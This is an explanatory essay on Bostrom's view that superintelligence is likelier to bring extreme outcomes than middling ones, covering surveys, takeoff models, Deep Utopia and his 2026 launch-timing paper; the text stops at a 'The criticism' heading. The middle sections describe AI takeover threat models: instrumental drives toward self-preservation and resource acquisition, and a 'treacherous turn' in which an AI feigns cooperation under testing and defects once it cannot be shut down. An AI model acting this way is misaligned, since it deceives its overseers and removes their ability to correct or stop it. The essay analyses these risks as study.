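# Nick Bostrom on extreme outcomes from superintelligence

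## What Bostrom claims and how strongly

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who writes about the long-term future of humanity, especially what would follow if people built machines far more intelligent than themselves. He founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University in 2005 and directed it until it closed in 2024. Of his books, *Superintelligence* (2014) is mainly about how superintelligent machines might ruin humanity's future, and *Deep Utopia* (2024) is about what people would live for if everything went well.

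Early in *Superintelligence*, Bostrom mentions almost in passing that he thinks an extreme outcome, good or bad, is somewhat more likely than anything in between. Many readers took him to be making the stronger claim that doom is coming, and by 2015 he was correcting them. How much he claims depends on a few words that he uses in a special sense.

A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. The chess program that beat the world champion in 1997 was not a superintelligence, because it surpassed people only at chess.

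Bostrom defines an *existential catastrophe* as an event that wipes out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtails its potential. A comfortable society that had permanently cut itself off from nearly all of its potential would count, even if nobody died, so some futures that most people would call middling are existential catastrophes by his definition.

A civilisation reaches *technological maturity* when it has nearly all the control over nature that is physically possible. Further invention would then add little, and how people use their powers would matter more than gaining new ones.

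In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Bostrom defined a *singleton* as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine that nobody can thwart, or a moral code that everyone follows and enforces. Bostrom thought it "more likely true than not" that life from Earth will eventually form one. He said a singleton could be good, bad or neutral, but a bad one would have no rivals to overtake it and might last forever.

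### The passage on page 25

The central text is a short paragraph near the end of the first chapter, on page 25 of the 2016 paperback. After reviewing a survey of experts on machine intelligence, Bostrom says where he differs from them. He expects superintelligence to follow human-level machine intelligence sooner than they do. He also has "a more polarized outlook on the consequences", and thinks an extremely good or an extremely bad outcome is "somewhat more likely than a more balanced outcome". He says the reasons will become clear later in the book.

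Bostrom's claim is modest. He says the outcome is more likely to be extremely good or extremely bad than somewhere in between, which means the two extremes together have a probability above one half. "Somewhat" suggests that it is not much above; 55 or 60 per cent would fit, leaving 45 or 40 per cent for a moderate outcome. He gives no separate probabilities for the two extremes, and they can't be derived from his claim. It holds if an extremely good outcome has a probability of 50 per cent and an extremely bad one 5 per cent, or the reverse.

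The claim is also conditional, because the survey question he was answering was based on the assumption that human-level machine intelligence will exist at some point. One can accept the polarised outlook and still doubt that such machines are coming soon. Bostrom was more cautious about dates than the experts. Their median answers left a 10 per cent chance that human-level machines would not have arrived by 2075, while he thought the chance was higher than 10 per cent even for 2100.

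### The experts he was disagreeing with

Bostrom had run the survey with the philosopher Vincent Müller in 2012 and 2013. They wrote to 549 people in four groups, and 170 replied, as they report in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). One group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI in Thessaloniki (PT-AI). Another had attended two Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the attempt to build machines with broad rather than specialised ability. The other two groups were the members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence (EETN) and the hundred most cited living authors in the field (TOP100), of whom 29 replied.

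The questionnaire defined the machines as able to "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". Respondents divided 100 percentage points among five descriptions of the overall long-run impact on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)". On average, the combined sample gave 24 per cent to extremely good, 28 to on balance good, 17 to more or less neutral, 13 to on balance bad and 18 to extremely bad. The two extremes therefore received 42 per cent and the three middle options 58. The TOP100 group was much less polarised, giving 20 per cent to extremely good and 8 to extremely bad, a total of 28 per cent for the extremes and 72 for the middle.

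Bostrom must mean all three middle boxes when he writes "a more balanced outcome" in the book. If he meant only the neutral box, the experts, who gave 42% to the extremes and 17% to neutral, would already have agreed with him, and he would have had no difference to report. He therefore puts at least 8 percentage points more on the extremes than the combined sample did, and at least 22 more than the most cited authors did.

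The distance also varies by group. The AGI conference-goers, who supplied 72 of the 170 replies, gave extreme outcomes a 52 per cent probability, so they already held Bostrom's view. The average for the other three groups was about a third. Müller and Bostrom had hosted or organised the Oxford meetings that the AGI group attended. The polarised outlook was therefore common among people who came to Oxford to discuss general AI, but unusual among leading AI researchers.

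The results also depend on who declined to answer. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and long-standing critic of AI, refused to fill in what he called "such a biased questionnaire". Müller and Bostrom followed up with 28 people who had not replied, to find out whether their views differed, and got three more answers. In the book Bostrom warns against reading much into such polls because of small samples, selection bias and, above all, the unreliability of the opinions themselves. He draws only what he calls a weak conclusion, that a wide range of outcomes, including both extremes, may have a significant chance of occurring.

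### Has expert opinion moved towards his?

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has since asked far larger samples the same question. Its newest round with published results appears to be the *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). Katja Grace, the survey's lead author, wrote in July 2025 that results of a 2024 round "should be out soon", in reply to AlexChalk's forum question *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025). But in November 2026, Kauk still used researchers' 2023 answers as the human benchmark for the estimates of 241 language models in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026).

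For the 2023 survey, AI Impacts emailed people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022 and offered them $50 to take part. The emails reached 18,459 working addresses. Of these people, 2,778 (15 per cent) answered at least one question, and 2,704 answered the one about long-run impact. The table shows the average answers from both surveys in per cent. The last two columns are sums of the others, and some rows total one point more or less than 100 because of rounding.

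| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad | Two extremes | Middle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI, 2012 | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 | 35 | 64 |
| AGI, 2012 | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 | 52 | 49 |
| EETN, 2013 | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 | 37 | 63 |
| TOP100, 2013 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 | 28 | 72 |
| All four groups | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 | 42 | 58 |
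| AI authors, 2023 | 23 | 29 | 21 | 18 | 9 | 32 | 68 |

Opinion seems to have moved ten points away from Bostrom when compared with the combined earlier sample. I think that comparison is weak, because the earlier sample was mostly philosophers and AGI enthusiasts, while the later one consists of published AI researchers. The two technical groups in the earlier sample, EETN and TOP100, make a fairer baseline. Pooled by number of replies, they put 32 per cent on the extremes, the same as in 2023. These groups had only 55 people in total, so the match is partly luck, but it gives no sign of a shift towards Bostrom.

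Two changes in the wording should, if anything, have raised the probability that later respondents gave to extreme outcomes. AI Impacts defined the machines more strictly, as able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It also gave "rapid growth in human flourishing" as an example of an extremely good outcome, which is a lower bar than anything in *Deep Utopia*. The probability given to extreme outcomes still stayed at about a third.

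Estimates in the AI Impacts surveys have drifted slightly the other way. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14 per cent in 2022 to 9 per cent in 2023. The median for an extremely good outcome was 20 per cent in 2016 and 10 per cent in both later rounds. Researchers also still disagree with Bostrom about how quickly superintelligence would follow human-level AI. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that vastly superhuman machines would follow within two years of human-level ones, much as in Müller and Bostrom's survey a decade before.

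These numbers are too uncertain to support fine distinctions. When AI Impacts asked some of the same people directly for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, the average answer was 16.2 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for the "extremely bad" category. Changing the question moved the result by about 7 points, nearly as much as the gap between Bostrom's estimate and that of his combined sample.

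More recent polls measure other things. In Forecasting Research's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a panel rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a scale where electricity stands at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. The experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 in nine months, and they gave levels 9 and 10 a combined 35 per cent. They have moved towards expecting a very large impact, but the scale doesn't measure whether that impact is good or bad, and most people would consider electricity good on balance. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. A researcher could favour this while putting the risk of catastrophe at 5 per cent, so the result is little evidence of how polarised researchers'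 expectations are.

### Three claims that readers confuse

Bostrom claims that catastrophe and utopia are both possible outcomes of superintelligence, and that together they are more likely than anything in between. He does not claim, in the page 25 passage or in his 2015 interview, that catastrophe is more likely than utopia.

The Register's interview, *Meet the man who inspired Elon Musk's fear of the robot uprising*, is good evidence only that Bostrom thinks extreme outcomes are possible. He told the reporter that "both outcomes are on the table, the extremely good and the extremely bad". Grace and colleagues found that 64 per cent of survey respondents also gave some probability to both. Bostrom called his view "more balanced", by which he meant that he was not the pessimist people took him for, whereas in the book a balanced outcome is a middling one. The interview doesn't contradict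 the book, because he can be even-handed about the two extremes and still doubt that the outcome will fall between them.

On page 25, Bostrom says that extreme outcomes are more likely than middling ones, and he speaks expressly of "my own views". This matters because, as he explains on his website, many of his papers trace what would follow from assumptions he may not hold. He complains there that people misread him after seeing only part of his work, and he describes his overall views as "far more nuanced, complex, and tentative". The judgement on page 25 is hedged, and the survey doesn't support it, so it depends on his reasons for expecting a middling world not to last.

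Bostrom spends most of *Superintelligence* on what could go wrong, which understandably leads people to believe he thinks catastrophe is more likely than utopia. He told The Register that he focuses on the downsides to see what work people need to do, and that there was "a good chance" of "a really utopian future" if "we get our act together". Brundage (2015), reviewing the book in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, interprets him as arguing that the outcome is likely to be catastrophic by default, meaning if nobody takes great care in design and governance, and sees this as a reason to take that care.

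Suppose, for illustration, that catastrophe has an 80 per cent chance if nobody learns to control a superintelligence and a 5 per cent chance if somebody does, and that the chance of learning in time is 70 per cent. The overall chance of catastrophe is then 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.05, or about 28 per cent. Someone with those beliefs would call catastrophe the default and still expect to avoid it. If the chance of learning in time were low enough, catastrophe would be the most likely result. Bostrom doesn't estimate that chance on page 25. The chapter in which he argues for the danger is titled "Is the default outcome doom?"

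## Why he treats catastrophe as a plausible default

*Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map on the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology's website, summarizes Bostrom's view that existential catastrophe is "a plausible default outcome" of an explosion in machine intelligence. He argues that a machine might quickly go from human-level intelligence to far beyond it and might then be able to overpower everyone else, and that its intelligence alone would give it no reason to want what people want.

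### The speed of takeoff

Bostrom calls the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence the *takeoff*. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. He thinks a fast or moderate takeoff is likely but doesn't rule out a slow one, according to *Superintelligence 6* (2014), a post in the online reading group that Katja Grace led on his book.

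In his formula, the rate of improvement equals optimisation power divided by recalcitrance. *Optimisation power* is the effort that goes into making the system smarter, weighted by its quality. *Recalcitrance* is the system's resistance to improvement, or how much effort each further gain takes. With I for intelligence and t for time:

dI/dt = O/R

Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, points out that Bostrom gives none of these quantities a unit, so nobody can use the formula to predict a date. It is useful for showing which assumptions lead to which kind of growth.

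At first, human researchers supply almost all the optimisation power. After what Bostrom calls the *crossover*, the system does most of the work of improving itself. Suppose that, well past the crossover, optimisation power O is proportional to the system's intelligence I, so O = aI for some constant a.

If recalcitrance stays at a constant k, then dI/dt = (a/k)I. Intelligence grows exponentially from its starting level I₀, following I = I₀e^(at/k), and every doubling takes the same amount of time. If recalcitrance instead falls as intelligence rises, so that R = k/I, then dI/dt = (a/k)I² and I = I₀/(1 − aI₀t/k). Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, and intelligence goes to infinity at the finite time t = k/(aI₀). Benthall adds that if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows linearly, without an explosion.

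*Against the singularity hypothesis* (Thorstad 2024) reports a worked example from Bostrom in which a system's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The example assumes that recalcitrance falls and that outside researchers contribute a constant effort, which initially equals the system's own and would by itself double intelligence every 18 months.

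Few if any researchers expect a real machine to reach infinity. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that the infinity comes partly from treating improvement as continuous. In practice, each AI system needs time to design and train its successor. If that cycle always takes at least a week, for example, only finitely many improvements fit into any period, so growth can be faster than exponential but never infinite. This doesn't undermine Bostrom's argument, which requires only a large gap between the leader and everyone else. Ord expects self-improvement to widen the gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind.

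Bostrom gives several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. The last missing insight might arrive when everything else is in place. The new system could then read the whole internet, and its owners could buy it much more hardware. A commenter in the reading group asked why a machine that could read so fast would not have read the internet on its way to human level. Later events support the commenter, since developers now train language models on much of the internet from the start. They also run them on vast numbers of chips, so neither reading the internet nor adding hardware is likely to provide a large, sudden boost.

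The other factor is optimisation power. *Superintelligence 6* uses Google to illustrate how weak self-improvement can be before the crossover. If Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend 0.5 per cent of their working time on searches, the company saves 0.05 per cent of its staff's time, which barely speeds up the next improvement. An AI system that does research is a better candidate for strong self-improvement, because it could in principle take over most of AI development.

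Thorstad doubts that growth would stay explosive for long enough to produce superintelligence. He argues that researchers make the easiest discoveries first, and that the rest are harder to find whether people or machines are looking. The chip industry kept doubling hardware capacity every two years between 1971 and 2014 only by putting in far more labour and money, because research productivity fell by a factor of eighteen. Bottlenecks can also limit growth. If engineers make nine tenths of an algorithm instantaneous but can't speed up the last tenth, the whole runs only ten times faster. Thorstad also recalls a model from 1960 that extrapolated population growth to infinity by 2026, whereas the world has about eight billion people.

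Diminishing returns don't rule out an explosion. In one economic model Ord sets out, if the amount of hardware stays fixed, the efficiency of AI systems, A, grows at a rate proportional to A raised to the power 1 + λ − β. Here λ, which is at most 1, measures how much extra researchers add when they work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Growth is explosive whenever β is smaller than λ. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.4, the power is 1.3 and the model reaches infinity in finite time. If β is 0.9, the power is 0.8 and growth is slower than exponential. Thorstad may well be right that ideas get harder to find, but the dispute is over whether a growing AI workforce can make up for it.

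### What a head start is worth

A *decisive strategic advantage* is a lead in technology and other resources large enough to permit complete world domination. Whether the leading project gains one depends largely on how its head start compares with the length of the takeoff. According to Katja Grace's summary in *Superintelligence 7* (2014), the leading projects in Bostrom's historical examples were a few months to a few years ahead of the next project.

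Suppose the leader begins its takeoff three months before its closest rival, both follow the same path, and a takeoff multiplies capability by an arbitrary factor of a thousand. The table compares the two when the leader finishes, first for exponential growth and then for the accelerating growth that comes from falling recalcitrance.

| Length of takeoff | Where the rival is | Leader's capability relative to rival's, exponential growth | The same, accelerating growth |
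|---|---|---|---|
| One week | About 12 weeks from starting | 1,000 times | 1,000 times |
| One year | 9 months in | 5.6 times | 250 times |
| Twenty years | 19 years 9 months in | 1.09 times | 13 times |

If the leader is three months ahead, a one-week takeoff gives it a superintelligence before its rival has begun. In a one-year takeoff, the rival is three quarters of the way through when the leader finishes, but if growth accelerates, the rival may have only four times its starting capability while the leader has a thousand times. Over twenty years of steady exponential growth, a three-month lead is a 9 per cent advantage, too small to conquer the world with. The lead in the last column is 13 times because most of the gain from accelerating growth comes in the final months, however slowly the growth begins.

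A large lead in capability may not give an equally large lead in power. *Superintelligence* compares the gap between a superintelligence and a person to the gap between a person and a mouse. *Superintelligence 8* quotes a review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who asks whether it might be more like the gap between an elephant and a mouse. Elephants have much larger brains than mice but don't rule them.

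Paul Christiano, who later led alignment work at OpenAI, replied to Bostrom in a guest contribution to Grace's 2014 post. He wrote that new technologies usually spread because a small group gains more by selling or leasing its invention than by keeping it. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he thought conceivable but unlikely. When a commenter objected that an AI could steal resources instead of producing them, Christiano answered that governments were more likely to seize a rich company's assets than the company was to get away with robbing the world. He agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could lead to a decisive advantage, especially if it surprised most of the world, but he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional without such change.

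By November 2026, Christiano thought rapid change was a serious prospect. In Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance that superintelligence will exist within a year if developers don't slow down. Patel's introduction describes this as superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government. Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in that year nearer 10 per cent than 1 per cent. This is compatible with his 2014 doubts about a decisive advantage, which depended on change being gradual or expected.

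The estimate is one person's judgement, although Christiano knows the field well and had recently joined OpenAI's board. It also doesn't show that any single developer would end up in control. Christiano fears that security at the leading laboratories is too weak to stop others from stealing their systems or methods, and a successful theft would erase much of the leader's head start.

### Why an AI might use its advantage

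A project with a decisive strategic advantage could use it to form a singleton, a world order with one decision-maker at the top, but it might choose not to. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not try to take over the world. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to form one. People tend to be averse to large risks, and human leaders have to worry about whether their subordinates will stay loyal, but an AI might not be limited in either way.

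One of the reading group's members illustrated the point about risk with a gamble that offers a 50 per cent chance of ruling the world and a 50 per cent chance of destruction. If an American leader in 1945 valued peace at 100, world rule at 120 and destruction at 0, the gamble would be worth 60, so peace would be the better choice. But if an AI valued every unit of resources equally and would control a million times more of them if it won, the gamble would be worth 500,000 times as much to it as leaving things as they are.

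The calculation depends on the AI wanting unlimited resources. An AI that could achieve its goals with modest resources, or that cared about following rules, might refuse the gamble. The American case is also doubtful. Another member noted that the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany, and that American bombers would have had to get through its air defences. If the United States never had a decisive advantage, its restraint is weak evidence of how people behave when they have one.

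### Goals and what follows from them

An AI that ruled the world would not be a catastrophe if it had good goals. Bostrom bases his doubt that good goals would come automatically on the *orthogonality thesis*, which he defends in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). According to this thesis, almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay or calculating the decimals of pi.

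Bostrom argues that a machine could be highly intelligent and still pursue a pointless goal, because by intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who doesn't care about any pain he will suffer on a future Tuesday, and so would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be a brilliant planner. Likewise, a machine could plan superbly without grasping moral truths, even if such truths exist and every fully rational being would obey them.

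Orthogonality is about which minds could exist, not which ones engineers will build. Bostrom also claims that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, would be easier to create than one with human-like values. This was more convincing in 2012 than it is now. Today's language models are trained on human writing and pick up many human-like dispositions, so it would probably take a special effort to produce a machine whose only goal was to calculate pi. A more realistic worry is that training might produce goals that resemble the intended ones in ordinary situations but differ in unusual ones.

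Bostrom's second thesis, *instrumental convergence*, is that some intermediate goals help with almost any final goal, so many different intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. A machine whose final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi will calculate more of them if it stays in existence, keeps that goal, becomes more intelligent, and acquires better technology and more resources. It could have reason to get rid of people without hating them, because they might try to switch it off and because they and their planet consist of matter that it could turn into computers.

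Bostrom allows for exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others would trust it to keep a bargain, for example, and one that faces equally powerful competitors might gain little from expanding. The argument is strongest for a superintelligence with no serious rivals, so it depends on the earlier claims about takeoff and decisive advantage. Anyone who rejects those claims has less reason to fear convergent goals.

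### Harmless-looking goals and the treacherous turn

Giving the machine a modest goal may not avoid the danger. Bostrom considers an AI whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it can't be certain that it has counted correctly, so it checks. Suppose there is still a one-in-a-million chance of a mistake, and another check would halve it. The benefit is tiny, but because the AI is trying to make its chance of success as high as possible, it will run the check if it has no better use for its resources. It will then keep checking and acquiring resources for more checks. An AI whose goal required only 99 per cent certainty would not have this reason to continue, though engineers would need to be sure that they had built one.

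Developers could also test an AI while it is still weak and release it only if it behaves well. Bostrom objects that the AI might make a *treacherous turn*. An AI that has dangerous goals and understands its situation has reason to cooperate as long as people can shut it down and to stop cooperating once they can't. If a dangerous AI would pass every test that a safe one would, passing is no evidence of safety. *The Superintelligent Will* describes a pi-calculating AI that works with people until it expects to get more decimals by destroying them, at which point its behaviour "would instantly take a sinister turn". In the takeover scenario in *Superintelligence*, the AI pretends to be friendly while it secretly prepares its plan, and then acts openly.

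For this to work, the AI must be good at deception before anyone catches it trying. An AI whose first attempts were clumsy would give people a warning while they could still correct it. But they would have to notice the warning and act on it, and Christiano told Patel that risk assessment and governance are probably not mature enough for that.

### From possible to likely

Goertzel (2015), an AI researcher who reviewed *Superintelligence* at length, objects that Bostrom's arguments show only that catastrophe is possible, while readers take them to show that it is likely. The objection applies well to orthogonality, which is explicitly about what could exist. It applies less well to takeoff, because Bostrom says that a fast or moderate takeoff is likely. Thorstad's objection, that Bostrom gives too little support for this claim, is the better one here.

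Bostrom's conclusion also depends on several things going wrong together. Suppose someone gives an 80 per cent chance to a fast enough takeoff, and the same chance to each of four further steps if the earlier ones happen: the leader gains a decisive advantage, an AI uses it, the AI's goals are bad for people, and nobody finds out in time. The chance of all five is about 33 per cent, which easily makes catastrophe plausible but does not make it the expected result. This estimate leaves out catastrophes that might come gradually or from competition among several powers.

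Bostrom writes that people might avoid this default through a deliberate effort to build a superintelligence that values human welfare. Christiano is not confident that the effort so far is enough. According to Patel's summary of the 2026 interview, Christiano thinks no single current approach has more than a 50% chance of letting people control a superintelligence, and he hopes AI systems will work out a solution during the intelligence explosion.

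## The good extreme in Deep Utopia and the 2026 timing paper

In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people build superintelligence safely and use its powers well, and asks what would then give human life a point. Because he assumes this success and doesn't predict it, the book bears on how good an extremely good outcome would be, but gives no reason to think one more likely.

Bostrom uses the term *solved world* for a well-governed civilisation at technological maturity in which practical problems no longer need human effort. If life there turned out to be comfortable but empty, this extreme outcome might not be good.

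### What a solved world takes away

Bostrom arranges utopias by how much they change. Older writers mostly imagined societies with better laws and customs, or with plenty for everyone. Bostrom goes on to worlds without jobs, then to a "post-instrumental" world, where effort has no practical use, and finally to a "plastic" one, where people can reshape their own bodies and minds. The table shows how a woman who runs every morning for several reasons might lose those reasons one at a time.

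| Kind of utopia | What changes | A reason for running that disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Better-governed | Institutions are fair and keep the peace | Passing the army's fitness test |
| Post-scarcity | Everyone has plenty of goods | Saving the bus fare |
| Post-work | Machines do all the jobs | Staying fit for a physical job |
| Post-instrumental | Machines achieve every practical aim better than human effort does | Becoming healthier or stronger |
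| Plastic | People can change their feelings and characters directly | Lifting her mood or learning self-discipline |

In his review of the book, also titled *Deep Utopia*, the philosopher Matthew Hammerton (2024) describes how exercise would lose its use in the post-instrumental world because tiny robots could condition people's bodies while they slept. Study would also lose its use if an AI could edit knowledge and skills directly into the brain.

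Bostrom considers the loss of jobs a "relatively superficial" problem. He thinks a society could prepare for it by teaching people to enjoy conversation, nature, sport, the arts and spiritual life. Many people who have given up work still study to learn something or exercise to stay well, but in a post-instrumental world they would lose those reasons too. Most of *Deep Utopia* is about this second loss, which he calls *deep redundancy*. A runner could still run because she enjoys it, but in a plastic world she could also remove that enjoyment, so she would have to decide which of her desires were worth keeping.

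### What could still have value

Pleasure is the easiest thing to provide. In *Book Review*, a post on his blog about *Deep Utopia*, Scott Alexander treats it as the worst case, in which people who could find nothing else to do would live in perfect bliss. Bostrom asks readers not to reject this just because drugs are the closest thing they know. The bliss could take forms as different as the joy of a first child's birth and the excitement of a scientific discovery, and technology could also supply a feeling of deep meaning.

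People who regard such feelings as cheating could spend their time on art and science instead, with minds improved to appreciate both far better than anyone can now. Bostrom is unsure whether a person who lived for a billion years would run out of interesting art. He points out that other pleasures can be enjoyed again and again, and that the 162,330th cup of tea, on someone's 200th birthday, may be no worse than one drunk a century earlier.

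Other people would want effort and a chance of failure. Alexander explains Bostrom's answer with the example of Mount Everest. A climber can already hire a helicopter to the summit, but this doesn't spoil the climb, because everyone knows the helicopter doesn't count. People in a solved world could pursue many activities for their own sake under similar rules.

Bostrom also suggests *artificial purpose*, meaning tasks that somebody sets up to give people something to aim at. An AI could design the tasks, or people could set them for each other. For example, one person might arrange to be sad unless another climbs Everest, so the climb makes a real difference to someone. Alexander finds this gimmicky and thinks playing for a community that cares about the result, as in the World Cup, would be more natural.

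Ties to other people and to traditions may be harder to replace. If a grandmother wanted her descendants to remember her, a robot couldn't do it for them. Nor could it observe a religious fast on someone's behalf. The same is partly true of raising a child. A machine might cook and teach better than a father, but it couldn't replace him for a child who wants his company.

According to the philosopher Thaddeus Metz, as Hammerton summarises him, a meaningful life involves an orientation towards the good that actually produces value, so people whose efforts were entirely redundant would not have meaningful lives. Bostrom asks why it isn't enough to love and appreciate the good, which they would have better opportunities to do than people have today. He develops a theory of meaning that allows for this.

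### What the reviewers dispute

Neither reviewer argues that a solved world is impossible. Hammerton calls parts of the book highly speculative and expects many readers to doubt that the problem is urgent. His main objection is about value. Bostrom suggests that wonderful experiences might make up for a lack of meaning, but he doesn't explain how to weigh one against the other. He also offers a theory under which utopian lives count as meaningful, but doesn't systematically defend it against theories under which they don't.

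Alexander doubts that some of the proposed activities would survive. If scientists could predict exactly what a weightlifter will lift from her genes and training, the contest would be about who missed the fewest training sessions. If people could redesign their bodies, it would be hard to define an unfair advantage. Religion might suffer too. A superintelligence might discover which religion, if any, is true, and worship without faith or mystery might feel like paying taxes. Alexander also wanted Bostrom to include a story set in his utopia, though he isn't sure he could write one himself in which the characters' lives would seem happy and meaningful to an outsider.

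The book contains a partial reply in its brief references to zones where people suspend utopia. A climber there would face a real risk of death, because no machine would rescue them. Alexander likes this idea best, and suggests that people could also give up knowledge there to recover faith or suspense. Bostrom doesn't work out what happens when a climber falls into a crevasse and changes his mind, which Alexander says somebody would have to decide.

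These objections weaken the case that a solved world would give everyone the best possible life. They give much less reason to think it would be only middling, since it would still free people from disease, poverty and forced work. A solved world could be disappointing in several ways and still meet the lower standard for "extremely good" that AI Impacts set in its survey. A reader who thinks real achievement matters more than anything else could disagree, and Bostrom offers no scale for settling the argument.

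### When a 97 per cent risk would be worth taking

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how much danger people should accept to reach the good extreme. He adopts a *person-affecting view*, which counts only the interests of people who already exist. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a risky operation. The patient may die in surgery but will certainly die without it. Similarly, about 170,000 people die every day now, without superintelligence.

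His simplest model has two options, launching superintelligence immediately or never. Without it, he assumes, people have 40 more years on average, which is roughly the difference between global life expectancy at birth, 73, and the median age, a little over 30. With it, medicine would keep everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07 per cent. Dividing 1 by 0.0007 gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Let x be the risk that the launch immediately kills everyone. Launching raises life expectancy if

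(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

In November 2026, IBTimes UK reported the 1,400-year life expectancy in *Former Oxford Philosopher Nick Bostrom Says AI Superintelligence Could Extend Human Lifespans*. Bostrom's timing paper assumes that successful medicine would achieve this. The figure is an average, and at a constant yearly risk of death, half of all people would die within about 970 years.

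Bostrom also considers a much smaller benefit, in which superintelligence extends remaining life expectancy from 40 years to only 60. The highest acceptable risk is then 1 − 40/60, or about 33 per cent. Someone who put the risk at 50 per cent should launch if success would bring 1,400 years but not if it would bring only 60, so the decision depends on the size of the good extreme. The exact figure of 1,400 matters less, because a remaining life expectancy of 80 years would already justify a risk of up to 50 per cent, and 400 years would justify up to 90 per cent.

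The limit depends on the quality of life after a successful launch as well as its length. If that life were twice as good as life now, the limit would double to 67 per cent in the 60-year case but rise only from 97 to nearly 99 per cent in the 1,400-year case.

The 60-year case is the closest the model comes to a moderate outcome. Anyone who expects superintelligence to bring little more than ordinary medical progress has no reason to accept the risks that Bostrom's main case would justify.

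### How long to wait

People could also launch later. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but other people die in the meantime. Let p₀ be the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and r the rate at which safety work shrinks it. The yearly death rate is m₀ before the launch (1/40) and m₁ after a successful one (1/1,400). Under these assumptions, the launch time that gives the longest average life is

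t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. The formula gives these delays:

| Risk if launched today | Risk shrinks 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 95% | 31 years | 15 years | 4.8 years | 2.0 years |

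If the risk of killing everyone starts at 50 per cent and shrinks by a tenth each year, the best time to launch in the model is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19 per cent. Another year of work would remove about two more percentage points, which is not enough to make up for the deaths during that year. If the risk shrinks by only 1 per cent a year, waiting achieves so little that the best choice in the model is to launch immediately, with a 50 per cent chance of killing everyone. Long delays make sense only when the initial risk is very high and safety progress is slow but still useful.

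Bostrom then makes the model more realistic. In the basic version, giving less weight to the distant future favours a later launch, because most of the extra years lie far ahead. A better quality of life after success favours an earlier launch. Risk aversion favours a later one, and few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining lifespan or die at once. These changes shift the dates, but the general pattern is still one of modest delays.

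The timing of the safety work makes a bigger difference to Bostrom's advice. Before anyone has an AGI system, researchers can study only its weaker predecessors. Once it exists, they can test it directly and use it to help with their research. Bostrom assumes that safety research will then progress very rapidly for the first weeks or months and fast for about another year, before returns diminish. A pause therefore improves safety most just after developers have built the system and before they deploy it widely. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In some of his scenarios it is worth speeding up development to reach AGI sooner, and in many the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years.

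Safety tests would help, because developers could launch early if the system kept passing and wait if it kept failing. The tests Bostrom models can separate terrible systems from tolerable ones, but they can't reliably distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one.

People who are old, ill or poor have more reason to want an early launch, because they have less to lose and may not live to see a late one. Bostrom therefore argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would usually make the best launch date earlier.

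Bostrom lists many ways a pause could go wrong, such as driving development into secret military programmes or becoming a permanent ban, but he doesn't conclude that governments should oppose every pause. He finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to use its lead to take precautions, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that current leads are a few months, which is shorter than many of the pauses he calculates.

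### The criticism

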